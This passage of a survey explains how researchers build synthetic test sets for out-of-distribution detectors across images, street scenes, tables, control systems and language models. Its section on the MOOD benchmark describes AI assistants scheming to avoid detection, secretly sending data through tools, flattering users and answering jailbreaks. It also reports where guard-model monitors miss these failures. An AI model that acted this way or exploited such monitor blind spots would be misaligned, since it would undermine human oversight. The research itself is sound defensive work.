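Yoon and colleagues tested 14 detectors. Three had known weaknesses and served as a check on the method, and the search found the blurry, nearly uniform images that they were known to accept. Six others were practically indistinguishable on real photographs of house numbers, where each had an AUROC above 0.99, but the search revealed differences between them. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC for telling ID images from the worst images found.

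| Detector | Real house numbers | Rotated, moved or resized | Recoloured | GAN images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSI (features learned without labels) | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure (trained on extra OOD images) | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ROWL (has added "background" classes) | 0.997 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 |
| ATOM (trained on hard OOD images) | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
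| SNGP (distance-aware classifier) | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

The Mahalanobis detector did worst, even though its developers' procedure allowed tuning on 1,000 real house-number images. It confidently accepted pink and cyan images. CSI did best, but its training had used transformations similar to those of the first two generators, so its scores on those two are inflated. It also lost its lead on faces, where its AUROC for GAN images was 0.484, compared with 0.771 for ATOM. Some failures on faces were systematic. For example, the SSD detector repeatedly accepted generated photographs of white, blond women.

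Each OOD image behind these AUROC values is the worst of about 2,000, so a low value shows that bad failures exist and that a search can find them. It does not show how common they are, which an ordinary test estimates by drawing OOD images at random. Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 images from a generator. An average-case test would give a detection rate of 99.9%, but even 2,000 independent random draws would include at least one miss with a probability of about 86%. The worst case matters most if an attacker chooses the inputs or if one miss could cause an accident. The average matters more for expected performance in ordinary use, provided the generator produces each kind of image about as often as it occurs in practice.

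Yoon and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts how many of 10,000 ID test images score lower than the worst image found. For CSI and the house-number GAN the count was 6,866, so a threshold low enough to catch that image would also flag about 31% of ID images. For a detector called CEDA the count was 0, meaning that the search had found a generated image that CEDA scored as more familiar than any of the 10,000 real ID images.

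The search can end at a point in the GAN's input space that produces noise instead of a realistic picture. Yoon and colleagues kept these images because they were still clearly not ID, but a detector's failure on noise is weak evidence of how it handles plausible house numbers. A search that finds no failures may also have been too short. To separate the effect of the search from that of the generator, a tester can also score randomly drawn images from the same GAN.

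The worst images are also specific to one detector. Outlier Exposure and CSI each detected most of the images that the search had found for the other. Testing other detectors on a fixed set of one detector's worst cases would therefore overstate their worst-case performance, as testing on a shared FGSM set does.

### Separating appearance from meaning

Yoon and colleagues still need an OOD dataset to start from. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues need only the ID training data. They generate *near-OOD* images, which look like the training images but belong to none of their classes, and *shifted* images, which look different but belong to one of those classes. These correspond roughly to novelty and covariate shift.

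To train such generators, they turn appearance and meaning into numbers. For appearance they use LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a pre-trained network and tends to agree with human judgements of similarity. For meaning they use the disagreement among several classifiers trained on the ID data:

MI(x) = H(average of the p_t(x)) − average of the H(p_t(x))

Here p_t(x) is the set of class probabilities from classifier t, and H is entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. If two classifiers both give 50% to "dog" and 50% to "cat", MI is 0, because they are unsure but agree. If one is certain of "dog" and the other of "cat", MI is 0.69. A high MI suggests that the image does not belong to a known class.

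The two generators then minimise opposite combinations of these measures, where λ_p and λ_s set the weights:

near-OOD loss = GAN loss + λ_p × LPIPS − λ_s × MI

shifted loss = GAN loss − λ_p × LPIPS + λ_s × MI

The near-OOD generator starts from random numbers, while the shifted generator transforms an existing ID image. Mukhoti and colleagues trained near-OOD generators with different values of λ_s and filtered the results. For ImageNet, they kept images with an MI between 0.4 and 0.8. An image with a lower MI may show a known class, and one with a higher MI may be too unlike the training data to count as near-OOD. The method requires several GANs and a set of classifiers for every new ID dataset.

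They checked the CIFAR-10 version with measures they had not used in training. By a standard measure of similarity between image collections, the near-OOD images were slightly closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is, and much closer than house numbers are. New classifiers mostly gave the shifted images their original labels, but did not do so for the near-OOD images.

The near-OOD images were hard to detect. With four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, every detector had a lower AUROC on them than on three of four real OOD datasets. The best detector on the best network had an AUROC of 88.6% on near-OOD images and 95.8% to 99.2% on those three datasets. It had only 77.3% on the fourth, Species, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 57% of a sample from Species showed ImageNet classes, which would lower any good detector's score.

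The result is less impressive because the images consist of patches from a known class in the wrong order and show no recognisable object. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that an OOD image need not show a real object if it has the right mix of similarity and difference. Such images may make a test difficult, but a detector that catches shuffled patches of a dog won't necessarily catch an unfamiliar animal.

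The generator could also favour one type of detector. It is trained to produce images on which classifiers disagree, and the best detector in the tests used the entropy of several classifiers' averaged probabilities, which is the first term of mutual information. The advantage may be small, because the detector used different classifiers from those that trained the generator, and it also did best on the real datasets.

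Mukhoti and colleagues used the shifted images to measure calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rather than to test detection, because the classes stay the same. For one vision transformer, this error rose from 3.6% on ordinary ImageNet images to 26.2% on shifted ones. The worst of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, at the highest severity, produced an error of 18.6%.

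### Placing objects in street scenes

A scrambled image is a poor substitute for a sheep on the road. de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, add realistic objects to real street photographs with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. The model fills in only part of the photograph, which is called inpainting. Their procedure, POC, has four steps:

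1. A segmentation model, which outlines whatever a text prompt names, finds "the road". The program picks a region there with a random size and position.
2. The diffusion model fills the region in response to a prompt such as "A good photo of" followed by the object's name.
3. The segmentation model looks for the new object. If it finds one, its outline becomes the label. If not, the program discards the image.
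4. The program blends the object into the original photograph with a soft edge, which undoes most accidental changes to the rest of the region.

The systems under test score each pixel instead of the whole image, because a car must locate the unfamiliar object. De Jorge and colleagues inserted objects from the same 25 classes, including wild animals and rubbish bags, into three collections of street photographs. They also inserted familiar objects, such as cars and people, as ID data. Without these, a detector could perform well just by recognising which objects the diffusion model had generated.

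All three collections used the same list of objects, so the researchers could study the effect of the background. They tested Mask2Anomaly, a detector trained on one of the collections, Cityscapes, with cut-out photographs of other objects pasted in. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD pixels, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary pixels in Cityscapes, 1.0% in a second collection and 6.2% in a third, which includes night scenes. The inserted objects' scores stayed high in all three collections, while the scores of ordinary pixels rose. In one night image, the detector gave the sky a particularly high score.

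This method controls which object appears and roughly where, and it needs no photography or manual outlining. However, it depends heavily on the check in step 3. A segmentation model finds clear, typical objects most easily, so discarding the rest may make the test easier. The diffusion model also tends to fill the whole region, which limits control over the object's size.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) describe further failures of inpainting in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. Sometimes the model adds no object. When it is meant to replace a car with a penguin, it may draw another car, and a check only for the presence of an object will miss this mistake. They therefore have a second model choose between "penguin" and "car". If undetected in a test set, such a mistake would penalize a detector for correctly treating a car as familiar.

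Ilyas and colleagues use these images only to train detectors, and test the detectors on real street scenes. Several other methods also use diffusion models to make training data. *GOOD* (2025) steers generation towards images that are improbable under the ID data, while *BOOD* (2025) and *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) aim for the boundary between ID and OOD data. Their success shows that generated images can be useful for training, but not that they make a fair test. De Jorge and colleagues used POC images for both training and testing, and the detectors trained on them scored best on the POC test sets. When POC images replaced pasted cut-outs in its training, the RPL detector improved on the POC version of Cityscapes but did worse on one set of real anomalies. Using the same generator for training and testing can therefore give a detector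 an unfair advantage.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses generated images to evaluate models that link images and text, not OOD detectors. For three classes per dataset, it generates ID and OOD variations of real images and discards those with severe flaws, unintended edits or a changed identity. It still describes full control over such a test set as an unsolved problem.

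### Driving into the failure

All the tests above score images one at a time, but a missed object matters in a car because of what the car does next. *SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) alters the camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator, while the simulated car drives, and records whether the car gets into danger. It offers 175 alterations from 15 categories, each at several strengths, drawn partly from Ceccarelli and Secci's work on camera failures.

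There are more than 30,000 ways to apply two of these alterations in order, and over five million ways to apply three, which is too many to simulate one by one. SiMOOD instead uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising combinations, then mixes and mutates them to make the next generation. *SiMOOD* reports that this cuts the time needed to find a set of hazards by a factor of at least ten in scenarios such as automatic emergency braking.

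The simulated car hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke and crashed into a fallen tree that its object detector had missed. Condensation on the lens made the detector report an object that wasn't there. In another case, the detector still recognised a pedestrian when either of two alterations was applied alone, but not when both were applied together, even at lower strength. A test set that applies one corruption at a time would not reveal this failure. The order of the alterations also mattered because, for example, noise added before a blur looks different from noise added after it.

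Many OOD inputs do no harm, and a simulation can show which ones are dangerous. It also gives the tester control over the whole scene, but takes more computing and setup. SiMOOD needed 2.7 GB of extra memory to alter images of 1,280 by 720 pixels. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one object detector, in variations of one fixed scenario, so their results are more informative about how to find hazards than about how often they occur.

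Simulated images can also mislead, because a monitor trained on real photographs might flag every simulated frame as OOD, with or without smoke. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) points to evidence that the gap between simulated and real images changes how reliable a system appears. To narrow this gap, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) passes the simulator's output through a generative network that makes it look more realistic. As with other generated images, the network could remove or alter the object that the test is about.

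## How are test sets built for tables, control systems and language models?

A tester who adds fog to a photograph can look at the result and see whether the stop sign is still visible. A tester can't check a row of bank or hospital data by eye, so they need a statistical definition of an unusual row. In control systems, each action affects what the sensors record next, which complicates testing. It is hard to find text unlike a language model's training data, because developers train these models on so much text.

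### Tables

Researchers who work on tables usually call unfamiliar rows *anomalies* or *outliers*. They often take a table made for classification and treat one class, such as malignant tumours, as the anomalies. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) shows how much such classes differ. In one table, the malignant tumours lie far from the benign ones and from each other. In another, the satellite images of diseased trees lie close together and close to the images of other land. A detector's average score over both tables is a poor guide to which kind of anomaly it can find.

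Their solution is to generate the whole table:

1. Take the ordinary rows of a real table and discard its anomalies.
2. Fit a statistical model to the ordinary rows.
3. Change the model in one specified way.
4. Draw new ordinary rows from the original model and anomalies from the changed one.

They also replace the ordinary rows, so that they know exactly how each anomaly relates to the data around it. If they kept the real rows, an anomaly meant to lie just outside a cluster could land among rows that the model had failed to capture.

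Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, a benchmark of 30 detectors, extended the method from three types of anomaly to four:

- *Local* anomalies lie just outside a cluster. The model is a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Replacing Σ with 5Σ stretches each cluster by √5, or about 2.2 times, without moving it.
- *Global* anomalies can lie anywhere. Each column gets a random value between 1.1 times its minimum and 1.1 times its maximum, with all values equally likely.
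- *Clustered* anomalies resemble each other. Replacing μ with 5μ moves each cluster somewhere else.
- *Dependency* anomalies combine values that don't belong together. The model is a vine copula, which describes how columns vary together separately from how the values in each column are spread. Switching off the first part makes the columns independent.

Suppose a table lists the heights and weights of four children and four adults. The recipes could then produce these rows:

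| Rows | Height (cm) | Weight (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, children | 108, 112, 116, 120 | 18, 20, 21, 25 |
| Ordinary, adults | 160, 170, 180, 190 | 58, 66, 76, 84 |
| Local anomaly | 110 | 30 |
| Global anomaly | 205 | 40 |
| Clustered anomalies | 871, 878 | 352, 357 |
| Dependency anomaly | 112 | 76 |

The local anomaly is heavy for a small child, although the table contains many higher weights. It starts as a random draw 4 kg above the children's average of 21 kg, and the stretching increases that gap to 9 kg. The dependency anomaly has a child's height and an adult's weight, each ordinary by itself.

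The clustered anomalies are absurd because multiplying the adults' mean by 5 turns 175 cm and 71 kg into 875 cm and 355 kg. The size of this shift depends on where each column's zero lies. A cluster with a mean of zero in every column wouldn't move at all, so its "anomalies" would be ordinary rows. The same setting can therefore make the test trivial on one table and impossible on another.

#### Which detectors suited which type

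Han and colleagues compared detectors that use no labelled examples and found that the best one depended on the type of anomaly. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of rows around a given row with the density around its neighbours, was best on local anomalies. The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour was best on global and dependency anomalies, and LOF was second on dependency anomalies. A one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around most of the data, was best on clustered anomalies, where LOF did badly.

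LOF's failure probably has to do with the anomalies in the benchmark's training data. Han and colleagues train on 70% of all rows, including anomalies, so a clustered anomaly has other anomalies as close neighbours. A detector fitted only to ordinary rows, as in most OOD tests, should easily detect people nine metres tall. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly six times, and the median AUROC of the detectors trained without labels fell by 16%.

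Knowing the type of anomaly often helped more than having labelled examples. Most detectors trained with some labelled anomalies did worse than the best detector trained without labels on local, global and dependency anomalies. They did better on clustered ones, where a few examples represent the rest well.

On the benchmark's 57 original tables, by contrast, no detector trained without labels was statistically better than all the others. Real tables mix types of anomaly, which can hide each detector's strengths. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) imitates this mix by generating a quarter of each table's anomalies from each of four types. A single score on such a table may be more realistic, but it doesn't show which type a detector missed. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) summarises the pattern by detector family: methods based on neighbours and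 local density suit local anomalies, while methods based on projections and variance are more reliable on clustered ones.

#### How realistic are the generated rows?

Steinbuss and Böhm used a classifier to check whether their generated ordinary rows were realistic. They trained it to separate real anomalies from ordinary rows, once with real ordinary rows and once with generated ones, and tested both versions on real data. If the generated rows are realistic, the version trained on them should do almost as well as the other. Over 19 tables, the median drop in performance was close to zero for Gaussian mixtures and slightly larger for vine copulas. The check is less informative for tables on which the classifier does badly even with real rows.

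The method also shows how well any detector could possibly do, because the tester knows the probability density of both kinds of row. If ξ is the share of anomalies, the ideal score is

C(x) = ξ × p_anomaly(x) / ((1 − ξ) × p_ordinary(x))

This is the likelihood ratio from the first section, multiplied by a constant. Even this score produces errors, because some generated anomalies land among ordinary rows, and missing those anomalies isn't a fault in the detector. In a table with two columns, a third of the local anomalies fall within two standard deviations of their cluster's centre, as do 86% of the ordinary rows.

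Neighbourhood size mattered as much as the choice of detector. LOF with 5 neighbours was best on local and dependency anomalies and worst on global ones. With 100 neighbours, it performed close to chance on dependency anomalies.

Fitting vine copulas to wide tables takes so long that Steinbuss and Böhm left out two tables with 53 and 166 columns. They also dropped columns with fewer than ten distinct values, so the tests don't cover columns such as blood type. They suggest excluding detectors that use vine copulas, which would have an unfair advantage because their model has the same form as the one that generated the data.

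### Control systems

*OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on whole runs of LunarLander, a simple simulated spacecraft. At each step, a trained agent receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. The detectors learn from 30 clean runs and then score 20 runs for each of nine faults. A run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins at step 166.

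Three of the eight detectors (the Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder and kernel density estimation, or KDE) score how unusual the data at a step are. KDE does this by estimating how common similar data were in the clean runs. Two others learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) scores the prediction error, and ensemble disagreement scores how much the predictions of several models differ. The last three use the history of a run. "Time-series features" summarises a window of recent steps with statistics such as averages and slopes, CUSUM adds up small deviations, and the Lyapunov detector measures how quickly a run diverges from similar clean ones.

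For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and the average number of steps before it raised an alarm. A detector that never raised an alarm gets the maximum, 334 steps.

| Fault | What changes | Added to | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor noise | random errors in all readings | recording | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
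| Sensor dropout | some readings become zero | recording | time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | some readings change places in time | recording | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | readings shift and vary more | recording | KDE | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | readings arrive up to ten steps late | recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | an earlier action repeats | live run | KDE | 0.919 | 45.3 |
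| Scaled dynamics | each step changes the state too much | live run | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Action-dependent scaling | the same, but only when the main engine fires | live run | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | scaling grows over 200 steps | live run | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

#### Why some faults need a live run

A tester can add sensor noise to a finished recording, because the noise changes the readings and not the spacecraft itself. A stuck engine, however, pushes the craft off course, and the agent's attempt to correct the course fails too. If the tester only edited the recorded actions, the recording would still show the craft flying as though the engine worked, and no real fault would produce such data. *OOD-RL-Bench* therefore applies faults in actions and dynamics while the simulation is running.

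Adding faults to recordings leaves out the agent's reaction to them. In use, an agent that received noisy or late readings would act on them and might fly badly, which could make the fault easier to detect. But with recordings, the clean and faulty versions of a run differ only in the fault.

#### Matched-time negatives

Comparing a detector's scores before and after step 166 is a misleading way to evaluate it, because a landing changes as it goes on even when nothing is wrong. When the benchmark's developers pretended that a fault had begun at step 166 of clean runs, the Lyapunov detector got an AUROC of 0.812 for detecting it, because its scores tend to rise during any run.

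*Matched-time negatives* remove this effect. For each faulty run, the developers take a clean run with the same random seed and compare the two runs' scores over the same steps, from step 166 onwards. This lowered the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC over the nine faults from 0.901 to 0.539, little better than guessing. PEDM's average fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, the highest of the eight detectors.

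In live tests, the two runs diverge after the fault begins, so the comparison includes the fault's consequences. This explains why KDE was best at detecting the stuck actuator. The detectors' log records the action the agent ordered, not the one the craft carried out, so KDE can't have detected the mismatch between them. It flagged the unusual positions and speeds that followed.

#### Ranking well and warning in time

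Late readings and action-dependent scaling were the hardest to detect. Late readings resemble dependency anomalies in tables because each one is an ordinary state of the craft and is wrong only in combination with the action and the time. PEDM detected scaled dynamics better when the scaling was more severe. Its AUROC was 0.608 when each change in the state was 1.15 times its normal size, and 0.927 at 2.2 times.

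PEDM had the best average AUROC but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, whereas time-series features had an AUROC of 0.839 and took 49. Much of the difference in delay may come from the thresholds. PEDM raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the highest it gave to held-out clean data, while most of the other detectors use a high percentile of clean scores. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms.

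A detector can also have a short delay by chance, because one that raises alarms almost at random will eventually raise one after the fault. When readings were late, the detector using time-series features raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.533, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. When the dynamics were scaled, it took 27 steps with an AUROC of 0.899, so its speed there is better evidence that it detected the fault. All these results come from one agent in one simple simulation, so the rankings may not carry over to a robot or a car.

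### Language models

Developers of language models often add a *guard model*, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. It is hard to test a guard model on failures outside its training data, because existing guard models were trained on huge collections of unsafe conversations, and any new failure that a tester publishes may soon be added to these collections.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training their own guard models. They leave chosen failures out of the training data, much as testers withhold classes of images. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. A language model wrote the assistant's responses at various levels of harmfulness, and a second model judged the result.

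The benchmark has seven withheld failures, each with 583 to 2,203 test conversations. In three of them (scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour), the user's prompts are of a familiar kind and only the assistant's response is new. In the other four, the prompts are unfamiliar too.

Withholding a failure from training works only if the training data contains no examples of it. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples for each failure's defining property. It found "extreme sycophancy" in 100% of samples from the test set for that failure and 0.3% of those from the guard model's training data. For controlling behaviour, the figures were 92.8% and 7.8%. They attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the checking model. The underlying language models' original training text probably also described such failures, although Feng and colleagues argue that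 models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

#### Adding an OOD detector to a guard model

Feng and colleagues tested two main OOD detectors alongside their guard models. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, here one trained on the safe conversations. They combine the scores as

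S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_OOD(x)

They choose the largest weight λ that does not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the monitor catches, so they never tune it on the withheld failures. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raise an alarm. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model.

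| Withheld failure | What the assistant does | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | invents a tool or hides a tool's failure | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | secretly sends data or changes permissions | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | writes code with security flaws | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
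| Scheming | plans harm and tries to avoid detection | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | flatters the user instead of being truthful | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling behaviour | steers the user towards harmful actions | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven | | 31.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% for the full combination, because they also include familiar unsafe conversations. Both catch about 91% of those. The full combination improves on the guard model by about seven points in the published averages and about eight on the withheld failures alone.

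Other additions helped less. Taking the highest score from five guard models caught 29.5% of the withheld failures, slightly fewer than one guard model caught, because the five models' outputs were nearly the same. Adding a language model's own rating of its uncertainty raised the average to 34.0%.

The gain also varies with the underlying model. With both detectors, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor caught slightly more than a guard model about 20 times its size (29.9% against 28.5%). But on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, adding both detectors raised the average only from 32.9% to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

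In these tests on Gemma 2 9B, every monitor caught less than 10% of the tool-use failures and of the insecure code, except that two monitors relying entirely on a language model's ratings caught 14.7% and 13.9% of hidden tool use. Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a few strange words in a long, otherwise normal exchange barely change it. In one test conversation, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but most of the words are ordinary.

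The result also depends on which failures the tester withholds from the training data. When Feng and colleagues added the hidden-tool conversations to that data, the guard model's recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Leaving a failure similar to the withheld one in the training data would therefore make the test much easier.

#### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

The 1% false-positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues tested unfamiliar ones by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, the combination with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the combination with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The Mahalanobis detector correctly detected that the conversations were unfamiliar, but a monitor that blocks nearly all safe conversations in Swahili is useless for Swahili speakers.

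Adding only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the figure to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. Developers can fix a false alarm this way once they know about it, but the next unfamiliar but harmless kind of input could cause the same problem.

### Unfamiliar text written by language models

A language model can also write the OOD data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used such data to train detectors rather than test them. For OOD text close to the ID data, the researchers gave the language model Llama 3 70B examples of the ID text and asked for text of a related but different kind. For distant OOD text, such as maths problems, the model wrote a few examples, then used them as patterns for more. The researchers removed invalid, repetitive and overly long or short texts, and trained a classifier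 with an extra class for OOD inputs.

They tested the classifier on existing datasets. With 95% of ID texts accepted, it missed these percentages of OOD texts:

| ID data | OOD test data | Trained on generated OOD text | Trained on original OOD text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News-site comments | Maths problems | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News-site comments | Film reviews | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| News-site comments | ToxiGen (statements about minorities) | 12.7 | 4.8 |
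| Chats about unethical behaviour | Chats about sex, drugs and weapons | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Chats about unethical behaviour | Chats with discrimination and hate speech | 66.4 | 50.6 |

Generated text was a good substitute for maths problems but a much weaker one for text close to the ID data. It was still useful for training, since the best of four detectors trained without OOD text missed 61.9% of the film reviews.

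Test data would have to meet stricter standards than training data, starting with correct labels. Abbas and colleagues label all of ToxiGen OOD for a classifier that sorts comments into toxic and non-toxic, but ToxiGen's statements are themselves toxic or harmless. Of 86 ToxiGen statements that the classifier labelled toxic, 77 were toxic, yet the test counted all 86 as errors. Someone making a test from generated text would have to define what makes each text OOD, then have people or a separate model check it, as Feng and colleagues did for their withheld failures.

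The test would also need ID text written by the same language model. Otherwise a detector could do well by recognising machine-written prose, just as a detector of inserted objects could do well by recognising the diffusion model's output. MOOD reduces this risk because a language model also wrote the responses in its ID data. Feng and colleagues also found that the conversations in the test and training sets overlapped considerably in length and reading difficulty.

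A detector trained on generated text would need to be tested on text produced by a different language model with different prompts. The tester would also need at least a small sample of OOD text from real use, to check whether the generated text is about as hard to detect.

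## When should an alarm count as correct?

To score a detector, a tester compares its alarms with labels that mark which inputs are OOD. In a synthetic test, the labels usually depend on how the images were produced. For example, every image with added fog is labeled OOD, as is every image from a second dataset. Some of these labels will be wrong if the fog is too thin to matter or if the second dataset contains classes the model was trained on. Even correct labels may not suit the purpose of the test, because testers often want to know whether a detector catches the model's mistakes, and a model can be wrong on in-distribution inputs and right on OOD ones.

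### How much distortion makes an image OOD?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a classifier's accuracy on brightened CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. These figures don't show where the images stop being ID. If a tester labels the images at twice the brightness OOD, each one that a detector accepts counts as a miss, even though the classifier still gets four in five right.

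*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes three ways earlier work has labeled distorted images of known classes: all ID, all OOD, or split by whether the model classifies them correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to damage that makes the task impossible, with no universal boundary between them. Azeem and colleagues say a distortion has to be strong enough to turn an ID input into an OOD one, but a tester still needs a way to decide when that has happened.

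The tester can choose a **fixed severity** and label every image at or above it OOD. This is easy to reproduce and doesn't depend on the classifier, but the same setting affects some images more than others. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that brightening a dark photograph can make its objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one hides them. The test also becomes circular if the tester picks a severity because detectors start to respond there, since it will then confirm that they respond.

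Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 75%, their images at three times the original brightness would be OOD and those at twice the brightness would be ID. But this label applies to a whole set, and the classifier still classified 55% of the images in the OOD set correctly. The label also depends on the model, so two laboratories with different classifiers could label the same images differently. And nobody could use this definition to test whether OOD images cause errors, because a set only counts as OOD if the model makes enough errors on it.

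**Human judgement.** Hu and colleagues had about 2,000 people look for cars in images altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise. They measured the visual change in each image with an existing measure of image quality, visual information fidelity (VIF):

visual change = 1 − VIF

Hu and colleagues set the visual change to 0 if it was invisible or improved the image. Frost did not affect people's accuracy up to a visual change of 0.84. Hu and colleagues used these limits as requirements for classifiers, which should cope with any change that people tolerate. A tester could also use them as the boundary of in-distribution data. Unlike a severity setting, the measure accounts for the individual image.

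The weakness of the human limit is that people and networks find different images hard, which is also Guérin and colleagues' objection to human labelling in general. An adversarial image looks unchanged to a person, so it would count as ID however badly the classifier failed on it. A tester who uses the human limit also assumes that training made the model robust to the same changes as people, which may be what the tester wants to find out.

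A tester could label an image OOD if it lies far from the training images in a network's feature space. This is the most circular choice, because the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors also score images by this kind of distance. If the labels and scores come from the same network, these detectors will be right almost by definition.

The labels would also repeat the network's failures to distinguish new classes from the ones it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537. A boundary based on those activations would label many of the dogs ID.

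Measuring distance with a separate network reduces the circularity. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) used a network trained without labels on other photographs, and compared photographs of new classes with ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions of known classes. At similar distances from ImageNet, three recent detectors were better at flagging the renditions than the new classes. Distance therefore doesn't determine how OOD an image is, although it helps testers compare datasets fairly.

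Yang and colleagues also devised a check for tests that use distortion. They ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so there was no familiarity to detect and the AUROC should have been about 0.5. But the detectors tended to rate strongly blurred images as less familiar than clean ones, and noisy images as more familiar. Part of a detector's response to blur can therefore come from the blur's effect on any network, trained or not.

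Reporting the detector's alarms and the model's accuracy at several severities is more informative than relying on a single cutoff, because all four boundaries involve a choice.

### Known classes in the OOD set

When a tester uses a second dataset as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, many of its images can be wrongly labeled as OOD. Before building NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets that researchers most often use with ImageNet. They did not count unclear cases, and in three of the datasets, more than half of the images showed an ImageNet class.

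These images limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. Suppose that a share q of the "OOD" images shows known classes. A perfect detector gives all the real OOD images higher scores than any ID image, and scores the mislabelled ones like other ID images. It wins every comparison that involves a real OOD image and half of those that involve a mislabelled one, so

highest AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

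If the threshold lets 95% of ID images pass, it also lets 95% of the mislabelled images pass, and the test counts them as misses:

apparent miss rate = 0.95 × q

The table applies these formulas to the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

| OOD dataset | Images showing a known class (%) | Perfect detector's AUROC | Perfect detector's apparent miss rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5 | 0.70 | 56.5 |
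| Species | 57.0 | 0.72 | 54.2 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4 | 0.73 | 50.7 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6 | 0.79 | 39.5 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 0.90 | 19.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 0.98 | 4.7 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 0.99 | 2.4 |

Some of the overlap is visible in the class names. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Other known objects appear by accident, such as a plate beside a table knife, or a zebra in a collection of striped textures. Comparing class names can't find these, so someone has to look at the images.

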